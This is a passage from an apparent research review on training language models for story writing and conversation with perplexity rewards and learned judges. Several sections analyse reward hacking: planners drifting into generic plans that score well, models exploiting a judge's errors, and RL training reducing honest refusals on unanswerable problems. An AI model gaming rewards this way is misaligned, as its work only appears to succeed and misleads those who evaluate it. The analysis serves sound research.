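A transfer result should hold for at least one model outside the Qwen family, and some of the test questions should be newer than the model's pre-training data, so that it can't have memorised them. On tests as small as AIME, researchers need several training runs to distinguish a gain of one or two points from luck. They should also choose in advance which version of the model to test. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average, which tends to slightly exaggerate every gain.

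## Open-ended writing and conversation

A program that marks a model's mathematics during training can also mark it afterwards, but no program can mark a chapter of a novel or a reply to someone who wants advice. Researchers have to ask people which of two versions they prefer, or use a model to predict their preference. These comparisons are slow and noisy, and most teams that train on manufactured tasks leave them out.

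*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to plan the next chapter of a novel and rewards plans that make the real chapter easier to predict. RLP applies a similar reward to a single token, while these chapters average about 2,500 tokens.

### Planning the next chapter

One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acts as the planner. It receives:

- a sketch of the whole plot, including the parts still to come
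- a summary of the story so far
- notes on the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a synopsis of the next chapter, about 7% as long as the chapter itself

The planner reasons about this material and then writes a detailed plan. A second copy of the model, which stays unchanged during training, receives the material and the plan and writes the chapter.

The synopsis makes this easier than inventing what happens next. For one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, it includes Peter telling Carl that his son is missing, so the planner only has to work out how the scene might unfold.

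### A reward for lower perplexity

During training, the second copy doesn't write anything. It reads the author's real chapter and gives a probability to each token, once with the plan in its prompt and once without. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t)\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the chapter and *P*(*y*ₜ) is the probability of token *t*, given everything before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely tokens. The plan's score is the percentage by which it lowers perplexity:

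$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{with plan}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{without plan}}}\right) \times 100$$

Gurung and Lapata convert this score into a reward in four bands:

| Fall in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If a plan lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7, the reduction is 1 − 11.7/12.0 = 2.5%, which earns the full reward. A token's typical probability rises only from 8.3% to 8.5%.

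Before training, the plans worsened perplexity by 0.06% on average. The second band gives half the reward for a tiny improvement, so GRPO has something to reinforce early on. The team also sampled 16 plans per chapter to make a rewarded one more likely. The disadvantage later in training is that a plan that lowers perplexity by 4% gets no more reward than one that lowers it by 2.1%.

### What the judges preferred

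The data came from 30 popular novels, chosen because they were recent enough that the model was unlikely to have seen them in pre-training. Twenty-two novels supplied 1,004 training chapters, and four others supplied the test chapters. For the human comparisons, the team picked five chapters from each test novel and recruited judges who work in creative writing. For each comparison, a judge spent about half an hour reading the background material and two versions of a chapter, then chose the better version.

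Each pair of methods received 20 judgements, one for each chapter. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

| The trained planner's chapters against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters written without a plan | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Chapters written from an untrained planner's plans | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Chapters by a model fine-tuned on the training chapters | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The paper's headline figure is a 76.5% preference over chapters written without a plan (13 of 17 comparisons, excluding ties). With ties included, the win rate is 65%. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time.

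The second row is the most important because only that comparison isolates the effect of the reward. Both methods write a plan, but only one was trained. A split at least as lopsided as 11 to 6 would occur by chance about a third of the time, so this experiment can't establish that the training helped. The large win in the third row is a weak result because the fine-tuned model had overfitted to its 1,004 chapters and kept repeating itself. Judges also preferred chapters written without a plan to that model's, by 17 to 3.

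Chapters written with plans from a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model beat chapters written without a plan in only 9 of the 17 comparisons that had a winner. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models learn useful planning more easily, which is plausible, but testing it would require more than two model sizes.

Judges also disagreed. When three people judged the same 20 pairs of chapters from untrained models, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each comparison in the main experiment had a single judge, so other judges could have produced noticeably different counts.

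### Differences between genres

Gurung and Lapata report that the benefit was greatest in science fiction and fantasy. The table shows how often the trained planner's chapters beat chapters written without a plan, along with the average fall in perplexity. Some novels belong to more than one genre:

| Genre | Won | Tied | Lost | Fall in perplexity before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
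| Science fiction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.68% | 1.68% |
| Historical | 6 | 2 | 2 | −0.33% | 0.60% |
| Fantasy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50% | 1.11% |
| Romance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.27% | 0.91% |

The trained planner won all five science-fiction chapters, which came from one novel. Without that novel, its overall record falls to 8 wins, 3 ties and 4 losses. The fantasy results were evenly split, so the judges' choices don't support the claim about that genre.

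The results for historical novels also fit poorly with the idea behind the reward. Their plans reduced perplexity the least after training, but their chapters did second best with the judges. With so few judgements, this could easily be chance.

### Whether a more predictable chapter is a better one

The method assumes that a plan that helps predict the author's chapter will also help write a good one. A sensible argument for this is that judges in early trials almost always preferred the author's own chapter to a model's, so moving a model's writing closer to the author's ought to improve it. The synopsis already fixes the main events, which answers the objection that a good story could have gone another way.

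But a plan can make a chapter more predictable without capturing what makes it good. To lower the perplexity of a 2,500-token chapter by 2%, a plan must raise the chapter's total log-probability by about 50 nats. If the plan raises the probability of the culprit's name from 1% to 90% when it is revealed, that adds ln 90, or about 4.5 nats, which is less than a tenth of the required increase. Later sentences about the culprit add little because the name is already in the model's context. Most of the reward therefore has to come from small gains on hundreds of ordinary words.

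Of two sample plans in the paper, a person would find the one with the lower reward far more useful. Both are for a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* in which a group of girls cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained model's plan goes through the scene in order, from one girl's doubts about the spell book to the doctor vomiting in his office. It lowers perplexity by 1.50% and would earn a reward of 0.9. The trained model's plan lowers perplexity by 2.58% and earns the full reward, but its summary jumps ahead to the end of the novel and then repeats that the chapter "ends with a sense of closure".

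After training, the planner also copies much more from the material it receives. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that came from this material rose from 39% to 70%. Repeating a book's names and phrases just before a chapter probably makes the chapter's vocabulary more predictable. It may also help the writer by restating relevant facts, which could be why the judges didn't penalise the trained planner for copying.

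Gurung and Lapata tested the assumption by comparing how much each plan lowered perplexity with the judges' choices in 60 comparisons. The correlation was 0.33, which is unlikely to be chance but means that perplexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in preference ranks. The comparisons also come from three pairs of methods. If one method produces both better plans and lower perplexity, the correlation will be positive even if perplexity can't be used to tell which of two plans by the same model is better, which is what GRPO uses it for.

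### Penalising plans that would suit any chapter

In later work, the same laboratory found that the reward had encouraged empty plans. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that trained models drifted into generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They added a penalty for plans that also make an unrelated chapter more predictable:

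$$R = I(c) - 0.5\, I(c')$$

Here *c* is the real next chapter and *c*′ is a random chapter from another book. All the plans in a GRPO group share the same random chapter, so none has an easier comparison.

Suppose a generic plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter by 2.0% and of the random one by 1.6%. Its reward is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. A specific plan lowers the real chapter's perplexity by 1.8% but raises the random chapter's by 0.4%, so its reward is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. Under the original reward, the generic plan would have scored higher.

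The penalty made the plans much more varied. The ratio of distinct words to total words in the final plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. In one pair of examples, a woman called Louise is in a holding cell. The plan written under the old reward keeps returning to the chapter's ending, with statements that it is important to the story. In the plan written under the new reward, an officer accuses Louise, and she answers sarcastically while worrying about her brother.

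The penalty removes only half of a generic gain, so advice that lowers every chapter's perplexity by 3% would still earn 1.5. A plan can also avoid the penalty by naming the book's characters and setting, without being specific to the chapter. Taking the random chapter from the same book would prevent this, but Gurung and colleagues point out that it might discourage true statements about characters who appear in both chapters.

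They again collected 20 human judgements for each pair of methods. Judges rated chapters from the trained planner highest. A version that replaced part of its written reasoning with internal vectors, and so wrote 73% fewer tokens, came second. The untrained model and two other methods that use internal vectors in their reasoning were rated well below these. This order largely matches the methods' scores on the new reward, which supports the reward better than the earlier correlation did. However, none of the comparisons tested the new reward against the old one, so the evidence that the penalty improves the finished chapters is indirect.

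Training on novels barely changed the planner's mathematics or general knowledge. It scored 27.3% on a hard arithmetic test before and after training, and its general knowledge score moved from 78.7% to 78.8%. Much of the transfer between fields with answer keys may come from a model learning to open its reasoning with a better phrase. If the planner had learned only that, its arithmetic should have improved too. This argument is limited because the planner started from an instruction-tuned model, which may have had less to gain from a better opening.

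### From mathematics and puzzles to conversation

The next-chapter experiments both train and test models on fiction. There is little evidence on whether practice on puzzles, mathematics or document questions improves conversation. Zeng, Cen, Lu and their colleagues tested their models mainly on mathematics, programming and exams, so their results don't show whether the models also became better at conversation.

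In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while supervised fine-tuning often made the model forget general skills.

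This is encouraging for using RLVR to avoid damage. The tests included instruction following, which is part of conversation, but a reply can follow every instruction and still be bad advice.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, which Bhaskar, Ye and Chen published the same year, starts from the view that RLVR carries over poorly to open-ended requests such as planning meals or outlining an essay. In their method, the model writes a long chain of thought before answering real users' requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer. Models trained this way scored 3 to 7 points higher on three conversation benchmarks than models given ordinary preference training without the thinking, and 1 to 3 points higher on tests such as creative writing.

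Reasoning can help conversation, at least when the reward scores the conversation itself. The result is evidence for training on the target domain with a learned reward, but it doesn't directly support training on a checkable substitute. Models also grade these conversation benchmarks. If the reward model and a benchmark's judge both favour long or confident answers, as they may, part of the gain would not matter to users.

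DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a checkable reward is not enough. R1-Zero, trained with only rule-based rewards, did far worse on open-ended requests than the final R1. But this compares two trained models, so it doesn't show whether rule-based training made R1-Zero better or worse at conversation than it was before that training.

Training that rewards only correct answers can also make a model less honest about what it doesn't know. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested models on math problems that were unanswerable because necessary information was missing. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data reversed much of that drop, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. Advice carries the same risk, because people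 who ask for it often leave out something important, and a good adviser would notice.

### Finding plot holes

A checkable task can ask a model to analyze fiction rather than write it. Gurung and colleagues also trained on Flawed Fictions, a collection of 414 short stories. A language model altered some human-written stories to introduce a contradiction, and people checked the results. In one example, a girl with no bed of her own later returns to her small bed. The model being trained reads a story of about 900 tokens and answers whether it contains a contradiction. A program can mark the answer because the collection's makers know which stories were altered.

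Ordinary GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy from 57.3% to 88.7%. Spotting contradictions looks like a promising proxy task because a writer who can spot them might make fewer of them.

Another result makes it less convincing. When the team added a penalty for long responses, accuracy rose to 91.9% while the average response shrank from 115 tokens to 17, barely enough to state an answer. Finding a contradiction between two distant sentences would normally take explicit comparison. The model may have learned to do this without writing out the comparison, or it may have learned to recognise the style of the edits, since a language model made them. The test set also had only about 60 stories. Gurung and colleagues did not test whether the training improved the model's own stories.

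### A learned judge of stories

The main alternative to perplexity is a model that reads two stories and chooses the better one. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained such a judge at the Chinese company Alibaba. They started with over 4,000 pairs of story passages for which professional screenwriters had picked the better one:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair and made its own choice, twice, with the stories in opposite orders.
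2. The team kept about 1,400 pairs on which both choices matched the screenwriter's, and fine-tuned the judge to reproduce the analysis and the choice.
3. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs, plus new pairs on which several commercial models agreed. The judge earned +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

The judge is therefore itself a product of RLVR, with the screenwriter's choice as the answer key. On 500 new pairs, where a coin toss would get 50%, agreement with screenwriters was as follows:

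| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| Trained judge, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Reward model that outputs only a score, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |

Writing an analysis first seems to help a great deal, since even the smallest trained judge did far better than the large model that only produced a score. But the best judge is still wrong almost a third of the time. If it rejects better stories as often as it accepts worse ones, it accepts 68.3% of the better stories and 31.7% of the worse ones. The difference between these rates, which *Rate or Fate?* calls *J*, is 0.37. Because *J* is positive, training should still favour better stories.

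This estimate is probably optimistic. Li and colleagues chose test pairs that differed clearly in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, but one model's attempts at the same scene will often be close in quality and harder to rank. Training can also teach the model to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

To train the story model, the team picks one story in each group at random as a reference. The judge compares every other story with it and gives +1 to those it prefers and −1 to the rest. If the reference is the best story in the group, an accurate judge marks all the others −1, so GRPO receives the same reward for a decent story as for a terrible one.

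The story model had 72 billion parameters and extra pre-training on 30 billion tokens of story-related text. People compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the score-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

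The first row is much stronger evidence than the next-chapter experiment, because it has 15 times as many comparisons and a wider margin. The second row combines the effects of the new judge and a change to how GRPO weights confident and uncertain answers. When both models used the altered GRPO, the one with the new judge still won 62.7% of the time. The third row is weaker evidence about the reward, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from 2025, while its opponent had been trained to expand outlines into passages of up to 2,000 characters.

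### Choosing between the two rewards

The perplexity reward can be computed from any book with chapter summaries, without hiring screenwriters. The text being scored never changes, so a model can't earn reward by writing prose that appeals to a judge, though it can still exploit the reward in other ways, as the empty plans showed. The reward also applies only to plans for chapters that already exist. It can't be used to score chapters the model writes, so training improves the model's prose only to the extent that better plans do.

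A learned judge can score any finished passage, including one that departs from what an author would have done, so it is the more natural reward for originality. But it learns the taste of the people who labelled the pairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may not represent other cultures or ideas of good writing. The additional training pairs came from agreement among commercial models, so the judge may also have learned preferences that those models share and readers don't.

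The two teams used different models, tasks and human judges, so their win rates can't show which reward is better. A direct test would be to train the same model with each reward on the same novels, then have readers who had no part in training the judge compare the results.

### Judging a whole novel

Judges also have trouble with long stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked a model to list the contradictions in stories of different lengths, all written by an early version of their own system. The model reported roughly 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and the rate fell by about the same proportion again at 100,000 words. By this measure, the longest stories would look almost three times as consistent as the shortest. Wan and Chen attribute the drop to the judge, which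 can't list every error in such a long text.

A reward from such a judge would favour length over consistency. The judge therefore reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, but still uses all earlier text as evidence. This makes stories of different lengths comparable, though a story without contradictions can still be dull.

Wan and Chen also improved consistency without training a model. Their system writes one chapter at a time and keeps a structured record of past events, each character's situation and unresolved plot threads. In stories of about 10,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported contradictions fell from 9.3 per 10,000 words when the model wrote the whole story in one go to 6.4 with the system. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they fell from 8.0 to 6.8, although a simple running summary did slightly better, at 6.7.

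A trained planner should be able to beat a system like this, since keeping notes requires no rollouts or reward. Neither Gurung and Lapata nor Li and colleagues made that comparison.
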